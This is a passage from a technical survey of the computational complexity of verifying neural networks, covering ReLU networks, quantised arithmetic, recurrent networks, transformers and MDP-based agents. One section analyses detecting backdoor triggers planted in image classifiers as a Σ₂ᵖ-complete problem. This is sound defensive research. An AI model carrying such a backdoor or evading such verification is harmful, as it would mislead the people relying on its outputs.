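Suppose there are three colours with two points each. We label the red points 1 and 2, the green points 4 and 8, and the blue points 13 and 21. These labels have the useful feature that every pair has a different sum, so the sum 9 can only mean points 1 and 8. The network has one input for each colour. For each point with label a, three ReLU units compute a narrow spike:

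8·max(0, x − a + ⅛) − 16·max(0, x − a) + 8·max(0, x − a − ⅛)

The spike equals 1 at x = a and falls to zero at a distance of ⅛. For each line in the graph, three more units compute a similar spike on the sum of two inputs. If points 1 and 8 are joined, for example, the spike is where the red and green inputs add up to 9.

The network adds all the spikes together. Each of the three inputs can add at most 1 for landing on a point, and each of the three pairs of inputs can add at most 1 for landing on a line, so the output reaches 6 only if the inputs pick out three points that are all joined to each other. If the graph has no such triple, the output never exceeds 5. A verifier that checks whether the output can exceed 5 would therefore solve the graph problem.

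This network has one input per colour, however many points the graph has, whereas the earlier reduction from 3-SAT needed an input for every variable. Froese and colleagues also show that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this assumption, listing all the pieces is essentially the best possible worst-case method.

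The problem gets harder with more layers. It is W[2]-hard with two hidden layers, W[3]-hard with three, and so on, because each extra layer lets the network evaluate another level of "and" or "or" in a logical formula.

The one-layer result also applies outside machine learning. A zonotope is a shape formed by adding line segments together, such as a hexagon made from three segments in a plane. Checking a network with one hidden layer and no added constants is equivalent to checking whether one zonotope fits inside another, a problem that arises in robotics and control.

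Some other questions are easier for networks with one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and Martin Skutella showed in 2025 that deciding whether such a network ever gives two different inputs the same output is NP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable, with a running time of (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs. For 10 inputs, (d + 1)ᵈ is about 26 billion. Deciding whether the network always outputs zero takes polynomial time for any number of inputs. Each unit bends the output along a flat boundary, and only units with the same boundary can cancel that bend, so we can group the units by boundary and check each group. With two hidden layers, a unit's boundary can bend, and both questions become W[1]-hard.

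### One input and many layers

Checking remains NP-complete with a fixed number of inputs if the number of layers can grow. The gadgets described earlier show this for narrow networks with a single input.

A single number can do the work of many variables because layers can fold it. The function

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it ten times gives 512, with only 20 units. A deep network with one input can therefore behave differently on an exponential number of short intervals.

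*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) relies on a result of this kind to analyze neural additive models, which have a separate network for each input and add up the networks' outputs. Many researchers consider these models easy to interpret, and their additive structure lets one study each small network alone. But finding the largest or smallest output of even one of these networks is intractable, because the problem stays hard for networks with one input and one output.

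The difficulty also depends on the question asked. Froese and colleagues show that checking whether a one-input network can output every real number takes polynomial time. The test is to set all the added constants to zero, run the network on 1 and −1, and check that one result is positive and the other negative. The same question is NP-hard for networks with two inputs and any number of layers.

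The one-input hardness results matter little on ordinary hardware, because a 32-bit input can take only about 4.3 billion values and a computer can try them all. Bassan and colleagues also prove hardness for inputs that take finitely many values, but in that result the number of bits can grow without limit.

### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, or the closely related tanh. These functions are curved everywhere, so the network can't be divided into finitely many linear pieces.

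One can still write the network as a formula. A unit computes y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) exactly when y × (1 + e⁻ᶻ) = 1, an equation with multiplication and an exponential. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the phrases "for every" and "there is". He asked whether this is also true of statements that include the exponential function. Nobody knows, but Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true.

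If the answer to Tarski's question is yes, then verification of sigmoid and tanh networks is decidable. In 2023, Omri Isac and colleagues proved a converse for networks built from a particular set of smooth functions, including sigmoid-like ones. A verifier that always gave the right answer for these networks would settle Tarski's question, which is still an open problem in logic.

Isac and colleagues also showed that the problem becomes NP-complete if the answer may be off by a small numerical tolerance. The open question comes from cases where the output touches the forbidden set exactly, or misses it by an amount too small to bound in advance. These cases would rarely matter to an engineer, who could demand a safety margin.

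The obstacle also disappears when the requirement concerns the program that runs on a chip. That program computes a rounded version of the sigmoid on finitely many inputs, so an exhaustive search would eventually settle any question about it.

### Arithmetic on real hardware

Quantisation means storing and computing a network's numbers in a format with a fixed number of bits. Every network that runs on a digital computer is quantised in this sense, and engineers often use 8 bits or fewer to save memory. A network with 784 inputs of 8 bits each, enough for a small greyscale image, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to check one by one.

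*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that, for a network already in a given number format, deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete, just as for exact arithmetic. The problem is in NP because a bad input is again a proof of the fault, and the format keeps that proof short by limiting the number of digits. It is NP-hard because the network that encodes a formula needs only the weights 0, 1 and ½ and fairly small sums, all of which ordinary formats represent exactly.

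Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the higher complexity to the specification language, not to quantisation, which many readers had taken to be the cause. Linear specifications, such as "the output stays below 5", compare weighted sums with a threshold. Bit-vector specifications can also refer to single bits, so they can express "the last bit of the input is 0", which no set of linear inequalities can capture.

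The specification language is only part of the explanation. Alsmann and colleagues also prove that checking bit-vector specifications is NP-complete if the network is already in its final format. The complexity rises to PSPACE if the verifier is given exact weights and the number of bits to use. A bit count of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but it gives each input a million bits. A bad input can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem statement, so writing it down is no longer a quick proof.

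The problem stays within PSPACE for fixed-point numbers, which all have the same number of digits after the point, because a verifier never has to hold a whole input in memory. When we add two long numbers by hand, we work from the last digit and remember only the carry. Alsmann and colleagues describe an automaton that does the same for the entire network. It guesses the input bit by bit, stores the carries for all the weighted sums, and checks at the end that it guessed correctly which units are active.

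Floating-point numbers, which computers use by default, complicate this because each has an exponent that sets the position of the point. Adding two numbers with different exponents requires shifting one of them, and a large shift means storing many digits. If the exponent has a constant number of bits, as in the 32-bit format, the shifts are bounded and the problem remains PSPACE-complete. If the exponent can grow too, Alsmann and colleagues have shown only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP.

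With linear specifications, they conclude that the problem is NP-complete even when the format is given as a separate instruction. This is the least secure of their results, because their brief proof assumes that converting the network to the format takes polynomial time. It also uses a bound on solution length from exact linear programmes without explaining how rounding affects it.

Few of these distinctions affect an engineer with a finished 8-bit or 32-bit network, because verifying it is NP-complete for both kinds of specification. Such a network rounds its calculations, but many verification tools assume exact arithmetic. Alsmann and colleagues cite work by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, who showed in 2021 that this mismatch can invalidate a tool's guarantees.

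### Questions inside questions

Some security questions involve more than whether a bad input exists. Suppose a company buys a network that reads road signs and worries that whoever trained it planted a backdoor. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the image, such as a certain pattern in one corner, and then outputs the class the attacker chose. The company wants to know whether there is a pattern that makes the network output that class for every image carrying it.

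*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a September 2026 preprint by Wurm, classifies this question and several others. Wurm discloses that he used an AI model to propose some of the definitions and draft arguments, and says he checked every proof himself.

For the backdoor question, the natural proof is the trigger instead of a bad input. This proof is no longer quick to check, because we have to show that the trigger works on every image, which is itself a coNP-complete verification problem.

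Such problems form the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Like the arithmetical hierarchy described earlier, this hierarchy uses alternating blocks of "there is" and "for every", but the objects must be short and the final check must be quick. NP has a single "there is" block, and coNP has a single "for every" block. Nearly all theorists expect every level to be strictly larger than the one below.

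Wurm proves that the backdoor question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks if each part of the trigger takes one of finitely many values, as pixels do. The hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding, for a formula with two groups of variables, whether some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second. The trigger sets the first group and the rest of the image sets the second. The network counts the true clauses and outputs the attacker's class if any clause is false.

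A company could check for backdoors by running an ordinary verifier on every possible trigger, but a patch of nine greyscale pixels has about 5 × 10²¹ settings. Wurm's theorem implies that no method can replace this search with polynomially many calls to a verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The theorem concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to check.

The theorem covers triggers that work on every image. A buyer would also worry about a trigger that works on most images, but checking for one requires counting images, which is a different kind of problem.

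If the trigger's values can be any real numbers, the problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has proved it Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The obstacle is the value ½, which also spoiled the first attempt to prove ordinary verification NP-hard. In Wurm's network, setting a variable to ½ makes both "x" and "not x" false. For the formula "u or not u", which is always true, a trigger of ½ therefore makes the network behave as if the formula were false. The network then seems to have a backdoor that no trigger made of 0s and 1s could activate. Wurm suggests that this may be why some detection tools, which search over continuous values, report triggers that nobody planted, but he offers no experiment to test the idea.

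### Comparing two runs

A question about two inputs at once isn't necessarily nested. One example is confidentiality, which asks whether a network's output ever depends on a secret part of its input. For general programs, confidentiality is harder to decide than a "never" rule, but Wurm shows that for ReLU networks it is coNP-complete, like ordinary verification. This is because a network always finishes, so there is no need to wait to see whether two runs will eventually agree.

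To check that secret inputs don't affect a network's outputs, we build two copies of the network that share their public inputs but have separate secret ones, then ask whether their outputs can differ. A violation is a single combined input, so this adds no nested quantifiers. The same construction can check that a credit-risk score never falls when a given risk factor rises, and that changing a protected characteristic never changes a decision. Both problems are coNP-complete. The construction can also check whether an output narrows the input down to a small region, which matters to anyone who plans to publish the outputs.

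Wurm points out that strict independence from the secret is a poor requirement for trained networks, because most would fail it by tiny amounts. A more useful requirement is that for every person in one group, such as people with a medical condition, there is someone in the other group, such as people without it, for whom the network's output is nearly the same. Because "there is" comes inside "for every", the problem is in the class Π₂ᵖ, at the second level of the hierarchy. Whether it is complete for that class is open.

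### Uncertain weights

So far the weights have been fixed, but memory errors can change them, and analogue chips, which compute with physical quantities such as electrical currents, never reproduce them exactly. An engineer may therefore want to know whether some weights within the hardware's tolerance produce a forbidden output on some allowed input.

Wurm shows that this question is harder than the ordinary one because of the arithmetic, even though it contains "there is" twice and no "for every". Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by another weight w₂. If we know both weights, the output is a fixed multiple of the input, which a linear programme can handle. If we know neither, the requirement that the output equal the input becomes w₁ × w₂ = 1, which is a curve. Large networks can combine many such products into complicated systems of polynomial equations.

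The typical problem in the class ∃ℝ is deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. The class contains NP, is probably larger, and lies within PSPACE. Wurm proves that checking a network with uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-complete, even if the network has no ReLU units and only computes weighted sums. Such a network is easy to verify when its weights are exact. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when the tolerances on the weights shrink as the network grows. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

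The result suits analogue hardware, where a weight can drift to any nearby value. On digital hardware a faulty weight can take only finitely many values, so a short proof of a fault could consist of the faulty weights and the bad input, and the problem would again be in NP.

### The classes side by side

In the table, "exact" means arithmetic on real or rational numbers without rounding, and "hardware" means arithmetic with a fixed number of bits. Unless noted otherwise in a row, the networks use ReLU units and can have any number of inputs and layers.

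| Question | Arithmetic | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a bad input exist? | Exact | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| The same, with the numbers of inputs and layers fixed | Exact | Polynomial time | Froese and colleagues |
| The same, with one hidden layer and the number of inputs as the parameter | Exact | W[1]-hard | Froese and colleagues |
| The same, with one input and many layers | Exact | NP-hard | Froese and colleagues; Bassan and colleagues |
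| The same, with certain smooth activation functions | Exact | Decidable only if Tarski's question has the answer yes | Isac and colleagues |
| The same, with a small tolerance | Exact, up to the tolerance | NP-complete | Isac and colleagues |
| Does a bad input exist, for a network already in its final format? | Hardware | NP-complete for linear and bit-vector specifications | Alsmann and colleagues |
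| The same, with exact weights, a separately stated format and a bit-vector specification | Hardware, fixed-point or with a constant exponent size | PSPACE-complete | Henzinger and colleagues for hardness; Alsmann and colleagues for membership |
| The same, with floating-point exponents of any size | Hardware | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP | Henzinger and colleagues; Alsmann and colleagues |
| Is the output independent of a secret input? | Exact | coNP-complete | Wurm |
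| Does some trigger with finitely many possible values work on every input? | Exact | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Wurm |
| Do two groups of inputs give nearly the same outputs? | Exact | In Π₂ᵖ; hardness open | Wurm |
| Can weights within a tolerance cause a bad output? | Exact | ∃ℝ-complete | Wurm |

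## What happens when a model can loop or read inputs of any length?

A feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations, so its reachability problem is decidable. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, each time using numbers it computed in the previous step, called its hidden state. If the number of steps and the precision of the numbers are both unlimited, such a network can carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies to it.

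### Storing a counter in one number

The simplest proof uses a counter machine, also called a Minsky machine. It has a finite list of instructions and two counters, which hold whole numbers from zero upwards. An instruction either adds 1 to a counter, or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it isn't. Each instruction also specifies the next one. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine of this kind halts.

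A recurrent network can store a counter c as the number h = 2⁻ᶜ, so that counts of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, ½ and ¼. Halving h adds 1 to the counter, and doubling h subtracts 1. The counter is zero exactly when h = 1, and a single ReLU unit can test for this:

z = ReLU(2h − 1)

If h = 1, then z = 1. For any other count, h is at most ½ and z = 0.

The network has one unit for each instruction, which equals 1 if that instruction is current and 0 otherwise. Suppose instruction q is "if the counter is zero, go to instruction a; otherwise subtract 1 and go to instruction b". The network passes ReLU(q + z − 1) to the unit for a and ReLU(q − z) to the unit for b. If q is the current instruction, one of these values is 1 and the other is 0. If q is not the current instruction, both are 0.

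The network must also halve, double or keep h, depending on the instruction. Let i be 1 if the current step adds to the counter and p be 1 if it subtracts, with both 0 otherwise. The new value of h is

½·ReLU(h − 1 + i) + 2·ReLU(h − 1 + p) + ReLU(h − i − p)

Since h never exceeds 1, only one of the three terms can be above zero. For example, a machine that moves a count of 3 from the first counter to the second changes the stored pair from (⅛, 1) to (¼, ½), then (½, ¼), then (1, ⅛). Then z becomes 1 and the machine halts.

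No verifier can decide, for every recurrent ReLU network, whether a given unit ever becomes 1. Such a verifier could also solve the halting problem for counter machines, which is undecidable. This limit applies even though each network starts from one known state and there are no inputs to search.

This argument depends on exact arithmetic, because a count of c needs c binary places. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so if the counter is at 149 and the network adds 1, h rounds to zero and doubling it can't restore the count.

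### Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem

A model is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks are Turing-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* explains that their construction stores the tape's contents directly, so the number of times the network repeats is proportional to the machine's running time. A two-counter machine is far slower because it has to represent the whole tape as one enormous number and change that number by one at a time.

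A ReLU network can't read the first bit of a tape written as an ordinary binary fraction, because the network computes only continuous functions and the first bit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½. The number ½ is also ambiguous, since it can be written in binary as either 0.1 or 0.0111….

The solution is to write the tape in base 4 with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. A tape that starts with 0 now gives a number x of at most ½, and one that starts with 1 gives at least ¾. The gap lets two ReLU units read the first bit:

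b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

A network can store a string of bits as one number x by writing each 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. For example, 55/64 is 0.313 in base 4, which encodes 101. To remove the first bit b, the network computes 4x − (2b + 1). Here b is 1, so this leaves 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, the code for 01. To add a bit b at the front, it computes (x + 2b + 1)/4. Two such numbers, one for the tape on each side of the head, are enough to run a Turing machine.

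The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited steps, and units that clip their sums to the range from 0 to 1. Rounding would soon ruin the simulation, because each shift of the tape multiplies the stored number, and any error in it, by 4. An error of one billionth grows to about 1 after 15 shifts.

Bollig proves a related result for recurrent networks that read a string of symbols and output a score. No algorithm can decide, for every such network with ReLU units and a sigmoid output, whether some string scores at least ½. The proof uses machines that move at random between finitely many states as they read. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some string makes it accept with at least a given probability. A recurrent network can simulate the machine by storing the probability of each state in its hidden state and updating these probabilities with weighted sums.

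### Limiting the number of repetitions

*Iterated Narrow Networks* shows how the difficulty of the reachability problem depends on how many times a very narrow network is repeated. The network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and passes them through layers of at most four units, and each output becomes the next input. The reachability problem is to decide whether some starting point in a given region ever leads to a forbidden set.

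The region is usually a box, and almost no point in a box is a valid code for a tape. A simulation that starts from an invalid point is meaningless and could reach the forbidden set even if the machine never halts. To prevent this, the network uses its fourth number as an error flag. On each repetition, it checks whether the next digit is a 1 or a 3. If not, the flag rises above zero and stays there. The forbidden set contains only points where the flag is zero, so invalid codes can't produce false alarms. The network needs the flag because it can't first convert every point to a valid code. A continuous function from a box to the set of valid codes must send all points to the same code.

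The complexity then depends on the step limit and how it is written:

- With the limit in unary, where a limit of 1,000 takes a thousand marks to write, the problem is NP-complete.
- With the limit in binary, where about 67 digits can allow 10²⁰ steps, it is NEXP-complete.
- With no limit, it is undecidable, though one can still confirm that a particular starting point reaches the forbidden set by running the network.

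With a step limit written in unary, looping adds nothing beyond an ordinary deep network, because the looped network is equivalent to many copies stacked on top of each other. Approximation doesn't help in the worst case, since estimating the lowest output over all allowed inputs and steps to within any margin below ¼ is just as hard in each case.

The network has to stretch small differences to read the digits of a tape one by one, so a network that never increases the distance between two points can't do this. The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that bounded-time checking of these non-expanding networks is easier than NEXP.

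### Transformers that read their own output

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text, an attention layer scores every position it has access to and combines their information according to the scores. Practical models use softmax attention, which gives some weight to all of these positions and much more to those with high scores. Many theoretical models use hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the positions with the highest score.

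One pass through a transformer takes a bounded number of steps for a text of a given length. But a language model can loop, because it adds each token it produces to its input and runs again. It can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step that records the machine's new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, attention has to locate the last token written when the head was at the same place. The head's position after t steps can be as large as t, so a model that stores the position in a single number needs about log t bits.

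Pérez, Barceló and Marinković published an early proof of Turing-completeness in 2021, for transformers with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. Their proof relies on hardmax attention, as did every other proof until 2025. That year, *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, proved the result for softmax attention by simulating counter machines. The tokens record additions and subtractions, and attention recovers a counter's value by counting them. The proof assumes that attention scores grow with the logarithm of the text's length and that some units jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. For arbitrary inputs, the model also needs information about the distance between tokens. Without it, the class of programs behind the proof can't recognise palindromes.

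This transformer has a fixed size, but it is slow. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that the number of tokens grows exponentially with the running time of the Turing machine. Their own construction keeps softmax attention and rounds the numbers inside the network, but the network grows with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps. They argue that a 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's 2024 construction has a fixed size, but it needs so much precision that it can fail on short texts even at 32 bits.

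Brösamle and Eckstein also consider a model that occasionally writes a summary, discards everything else and continues from the summary. Its context then only needs to be as long as the memory the Turing machine uses, however long the machine runs. The table compares the constructions up to constant factors, for a machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of tape.

| Construction | Attention | Network size | Bits of precision | Tokens written | Longest context |
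|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hardmax | Fixed | log t | t | t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | t | Exponential in t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Grows with log t | log log t | t | t |
| The same, with summaries | Softmax | Grows with log s | log log s | t | s |

The fixed-size constructions imply that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer with unlimited tokens and enough precision, whether it will ever write a given token, such as one that calls a forbidden tool. Each of Brösamle and Eckstein's networks covers only computations up to a chosen limit, so their construction doesn't imply the same for networks of any one size.

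All of these proofs use weights chosen by hand, and training may never find weights that behave this way. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search that tries an option and backtracks when it fails. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed beyond a certain text length. Larger models handled longer texts, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic made almost no difference.

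### Models with an external memory

A memory-augmented model is a network that can read from and write to a separate store. Turing-completeness is easier to prove for these models than for recurrent networks, because the store holds the tape and the network only has to look up the machine's table. For each row of the table, one ReLU unit computes

ReLU(q + s − 1)

where q is 1 if the machine is in that row's state, and s is 1 if the head is reading that row's symbol. Exactly one unit outputs 1, and its outgoing weights specify the symbol to write, the head's move and the next state. Every value is 0 or 1, so 8-bit arithmetic computes all of them without error.

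Fixed precision doesn't make verification decidable for a model with an unlimited store if the model can reach all of it. A model that has to name each cell with a 64-bit address, for example, can use only 2⁶⁴ cells. A model can avoid this limit by moving one cell left or right at a time, or by writing longer and longer file names piece by piece. A store limited to M bits has at most 2ᴹ possible contents, so verification becomes decidable.

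### Checking one pass over an input of any length

A model that reads a text once and accepts or rejects it always finishes. Questions about it can still be undecidable, as they can be for other programs that always halt, because the text can be any length.

The basic question is whether the model accepts any input at all, which is called the satisfiability problem. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, explain how safety checks lead to it. Suppose a transformer should accept a message only if a permitted value follows each key. To verify this, we check whether it accepts any message in which a key lacks such a value. This is the satisfiability problem with a condition on the input, so a general verifier must be able to solve satisfiability.

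The undecidability proofs use inputs that contain the record of an entire computation, which the model only has to check. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, do this for state-space models, an alternative to transformers. These models read tokens one at a time and update a list of numbers h by the rule

new h = A × (old h) + (a vector that depends on the token)

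where A is a matrix that may also depend on the token.

Each token of the input gives an action of a counter machine and the state that follows. The first layer computes each counter's value by adding 1 for every addition and −1 for every subtraction. The second layer looks up the machine's previous state and checks that the token describes a legal step. The third layer adds up the errors. The model accepts if there are no errors and the last state is the halting state. For example, if the actions on a counter are "add, add, subtract, confirm zero", the counter's values are 1, 2, 1 and 1, so the last token is an error. Adding a second "subtract" before "confirm zero" removes the error. The model accepts some input exactly when the machine halts.

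To recall a bit from the previous token, the second layer sets A to ¼, so h is the current bit plus a quarter of the old h. After the layer subtracts the current bit, the remainder is at least ¼ if the previous bit was 1 and at most 1/12 if it was 0. Comparing the remainder with a threshold between these values recovers the previous bit, and 6-bit arithmetic is enough.

The counters are plain sums, so processing an input of n tokens never requires numbers larger than n. The problem therefore remains undecidable even when precision grows only with log n.

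Sälzer and colleagues prove the same undecidability result for transformer encoders, which read a whole input and give one verdict. Their proof starts from the problem of covering a grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match, since the grid's rows can encode successive configurations of a Turing machine. The model reads the tiles as text and uses attention to compare neighbours. The proof relies on hardmax attention and a position signal that includes the sum 1 + 2 + … + i at position i. As with state-space models, the problem is undecidable even if precision grows only with log n. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), Sälzer and others extended the result in 2026 to softmax attention without position signals, provided that precision is unbounded.

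Limiting the length of the input makes the problem decidable. For a transformer class that includes the one in the proof, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. For state-space models, it is also NP-complete with a unary limit. With a binary limit, it is in NEXP and is NP-hard, or PSPACE-hard if the transition matrix A can depend on the token.

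### What fixed precision changes

Fixed precision also makes the problem decidable for both kinds of model, even if the input can have any length. A state-space model with L layers, each with d numbers of b bits, has at most 2^(Ldb) hidden states. With 4 layers of 16 numbers and 8 bits, that is 2⁵¹². If an accepted text is long enough, the model must be in the same state at two points, and it will still accept the text if we remove everything between them. The length of the shortest accepted text is therefore at most exponential in Ldb.

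A search for this text can guess one token at a time and store only the current state and a counter, so the problem is in PSPACE if b is constant. Alsmann and Lange show that it is PSPACE-complete for models in which A can depend on the token, even with 6 bits. If A is the same for every token, they prove only that it is NP-hard and in PSPACE. Recurrent networks with fixed precision also have finitely many states, so the same cutting argument works for them.

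Transformers are harder to cut in this way, because each position can attend directly to every earlier one. Sälzer and colleagues show that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a model accepts any input, is in NEXP for fixed-precision encoders with periodic position signals. Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring position, with ties going to the leftmost or rightmost. For these transformers, satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two models accept the same inputs.

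The cost comes from succinctness, meaning that a small transformer can describe a set of texts that other kinds of description need far more space to specify. Suppose a model accepts only texts of the form

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111c#

in which the binary numbers count from 0 to 15. Each # position attends to the previous # and checks that its number is one higher. With N-bit numbers, the model needs only a size polynomial in N, but every text it accepts has 2ᴺ blocks.

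The construction then places many such rows one after another and treats blocks with the same number as a column. A position can find the block above it by attending to the most recent block with the same number. This lets the model check a Turing machine's computation on a tape of 2ᴺ cells, with one row for each step. Such a machine can use the whole tape as a counter, and counting through every value takes at least 2^(2ᴺ) steps. For N = 10, the shortest text the model accepts has more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

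A finite automaton that accepts the same texts as a transformer needs a number of states doubly exponential in the transformer's size, and a fixed-precision recurrent network has to be exponentially larger than the transformer. A verifier doesn't have to store the whole text, but in the worst case it still needs memory exponential in the transformer's size. An algorithm that achieves this bound translates the transformer into a logical formula at most exponentially longer, then checks the formula using memory polynomial in its length.

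The problem's complexity depends on how attention breaks ties. It is already EXPSPACE-hard if every layer looks only at earlier positions and picks the most recent of the best matches, as the column check requires. If every layer picks the earliest instead, the problem is in NEXP. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave for future work the succinctness of fixed-precision softmax transformers, which are closer to practical models.

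Undecidable cases can still be manageable in practice. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a small language for programs that transformers can carry out. One program recognises balanced brackets by counting opening and closing brackets and checking that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary C-RASP program accepts at least one input. But the researchers could use existing verification tools by translating the programs into a language for embedded systems. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total for each of their benchmarks. These programs were short and readable, so the result may not carry over to the weights of a trained model.

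### Precision, length and steps

Every undecidable case above uses unlimited space to hold the computation, whether in the digits of a number, the input, the model's own output or an external store. In the table, "one pass" means the model reads its input once and outputs a verdict.

| Model | Precision | Input length | Steps | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent ReLU network | Exact | Fixed start | Unlimited | Undecidable |
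| Repeated ReLU network, 4 units wide | Exact | Four numbers | Limit in unary | NP-complete |
| The same | Exact | Four numbers | Limit in binary | NEXP-complete |
| The same | Exact | Four numbers | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder or state-space model | Grows with log n | Any | One pass | Undecidable |
| The same | Growing or exact | Limit in unary | One pass | NP-complete |
| State-space model, A depends on the token | Fixed, at least 6 bits | Any | One pass | PSPACE-complete |
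| Transformer encoder, periodic position signals | Fixed | Any | One pass | In NEXP |
| Transformer that attends to one position at a time | Fixed | Any | One pass | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Any network with an unlimited store | Fixed | Fixed start | Unlimited | Undecidable |

A deployed language model has fixed precision, a fixed context window and usually a limit on the tokens it may produce. Whether some prompt leads it to produce a forbidden text is therefore decidable. If the window and the token limit are at most polynomial in the model's size, the problem is in NP, because a bad prompt is a short proof of the fault. If the model chooses tokens at random, the proof also includes those choices. Showing that no such prompt exists is the corresponding coNP problem. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts, which is too many to try.

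Some applications let a model run indefinitely by summarising or discarding old text. The context window still limits what the model can store, in this example to about 1.7 million bits. Checking whether the model ever produces a forbidden token then takes polynomial memory but possibly exponential time. This puts the problem in PSPACE, the class Franco and Gershenson found for agents with bounded context and running time.

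If the model can also save files to an unlimited disk, the question is undecidable. With a one-terabyte disk it is decidable, but the disk alone has 2^(8 × 10¹²) possible contents, so an exhaustive check is still infeasible.

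## Can an agent's behaviour over many steps be verified?

An agent's actions affect its surroundings, often partly by chance. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

Suppose a delivery robot works near a staircase and is always in one of three states: in the aisle, on the ledge at the top of the stairs, or fallen. It can drive or park. Driving from the aisle keeps it in the aisle with probability 0.9 and takes it to the ledge with probability 0.1. Driving from the ledge takes it back to the aisle or down the stairs, each with probability ½. Parking leaves it where it is.

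In an MDP the agent always knows its current state, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it receives only an observation. Suppose the robot has a sensor that reports "aisle" or "edge" before each move and is right nine times in ten. If the robot starts in the aisle and drives once, it is on the ledge with probability 0.1. If the sensor then reports "edge", the probability rises only to ½, because a false alarm in the aisle is as likely as a correct report from the ledge. A good policy may therefore need to use earlier reports too.

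Calculating how likely a given policy is to reach the hazard in such a model differs greatly in difficulty from deciding whether a policy exists that meets a given requirement.

### Checking a given policy

Suppose the robot drives until the sensor first reports "edge" and then parks for good. This policy needs one bit of memory, to record whether it has parked. Let a be the probability that the robot eventually falls if it is in the aisle and hasn't parked, and let l be the same probability on the ledge. Then

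a = 0.9 × (0.9a + 0.1l)

l = 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5a)

In the aisle, the sensor reports "aisle" with probability 0.9, and the robot drives on. On the ledge, the robot drives only if the sensor misses the edge, which happens with probability 0.1, and half of those drives end in a fall. Solving the two equations gives a = 9/371 and l = 19/371, so a robot that starts in the aisle has about a 2.4 per cent chance of falling.

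Another policy parks only after two "edge" reports in a row. It needs a third memory value, and solving its four equations gives a fall probability of about 70 per cent. In return, the robot drives about 17 times on average before it parks or falls, compared with about 5 under the first policy.

The same method works for any finite model and any policy with finite memory. Fixing the policy turns the model into a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each combination of state and memory value then has one equation. For a parked robot the equation is p = p, which every number satisfies, so the checker first finds the combinations from which a fall is impossible and sets their probability to zero. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that sets of linear equations take polynomial time to solve. A model with 1,000 states and a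 policy with 10 memory values give 10,000 equations, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would need at most about 17 minutes to solve.

### Finding a policy that meets a requirement

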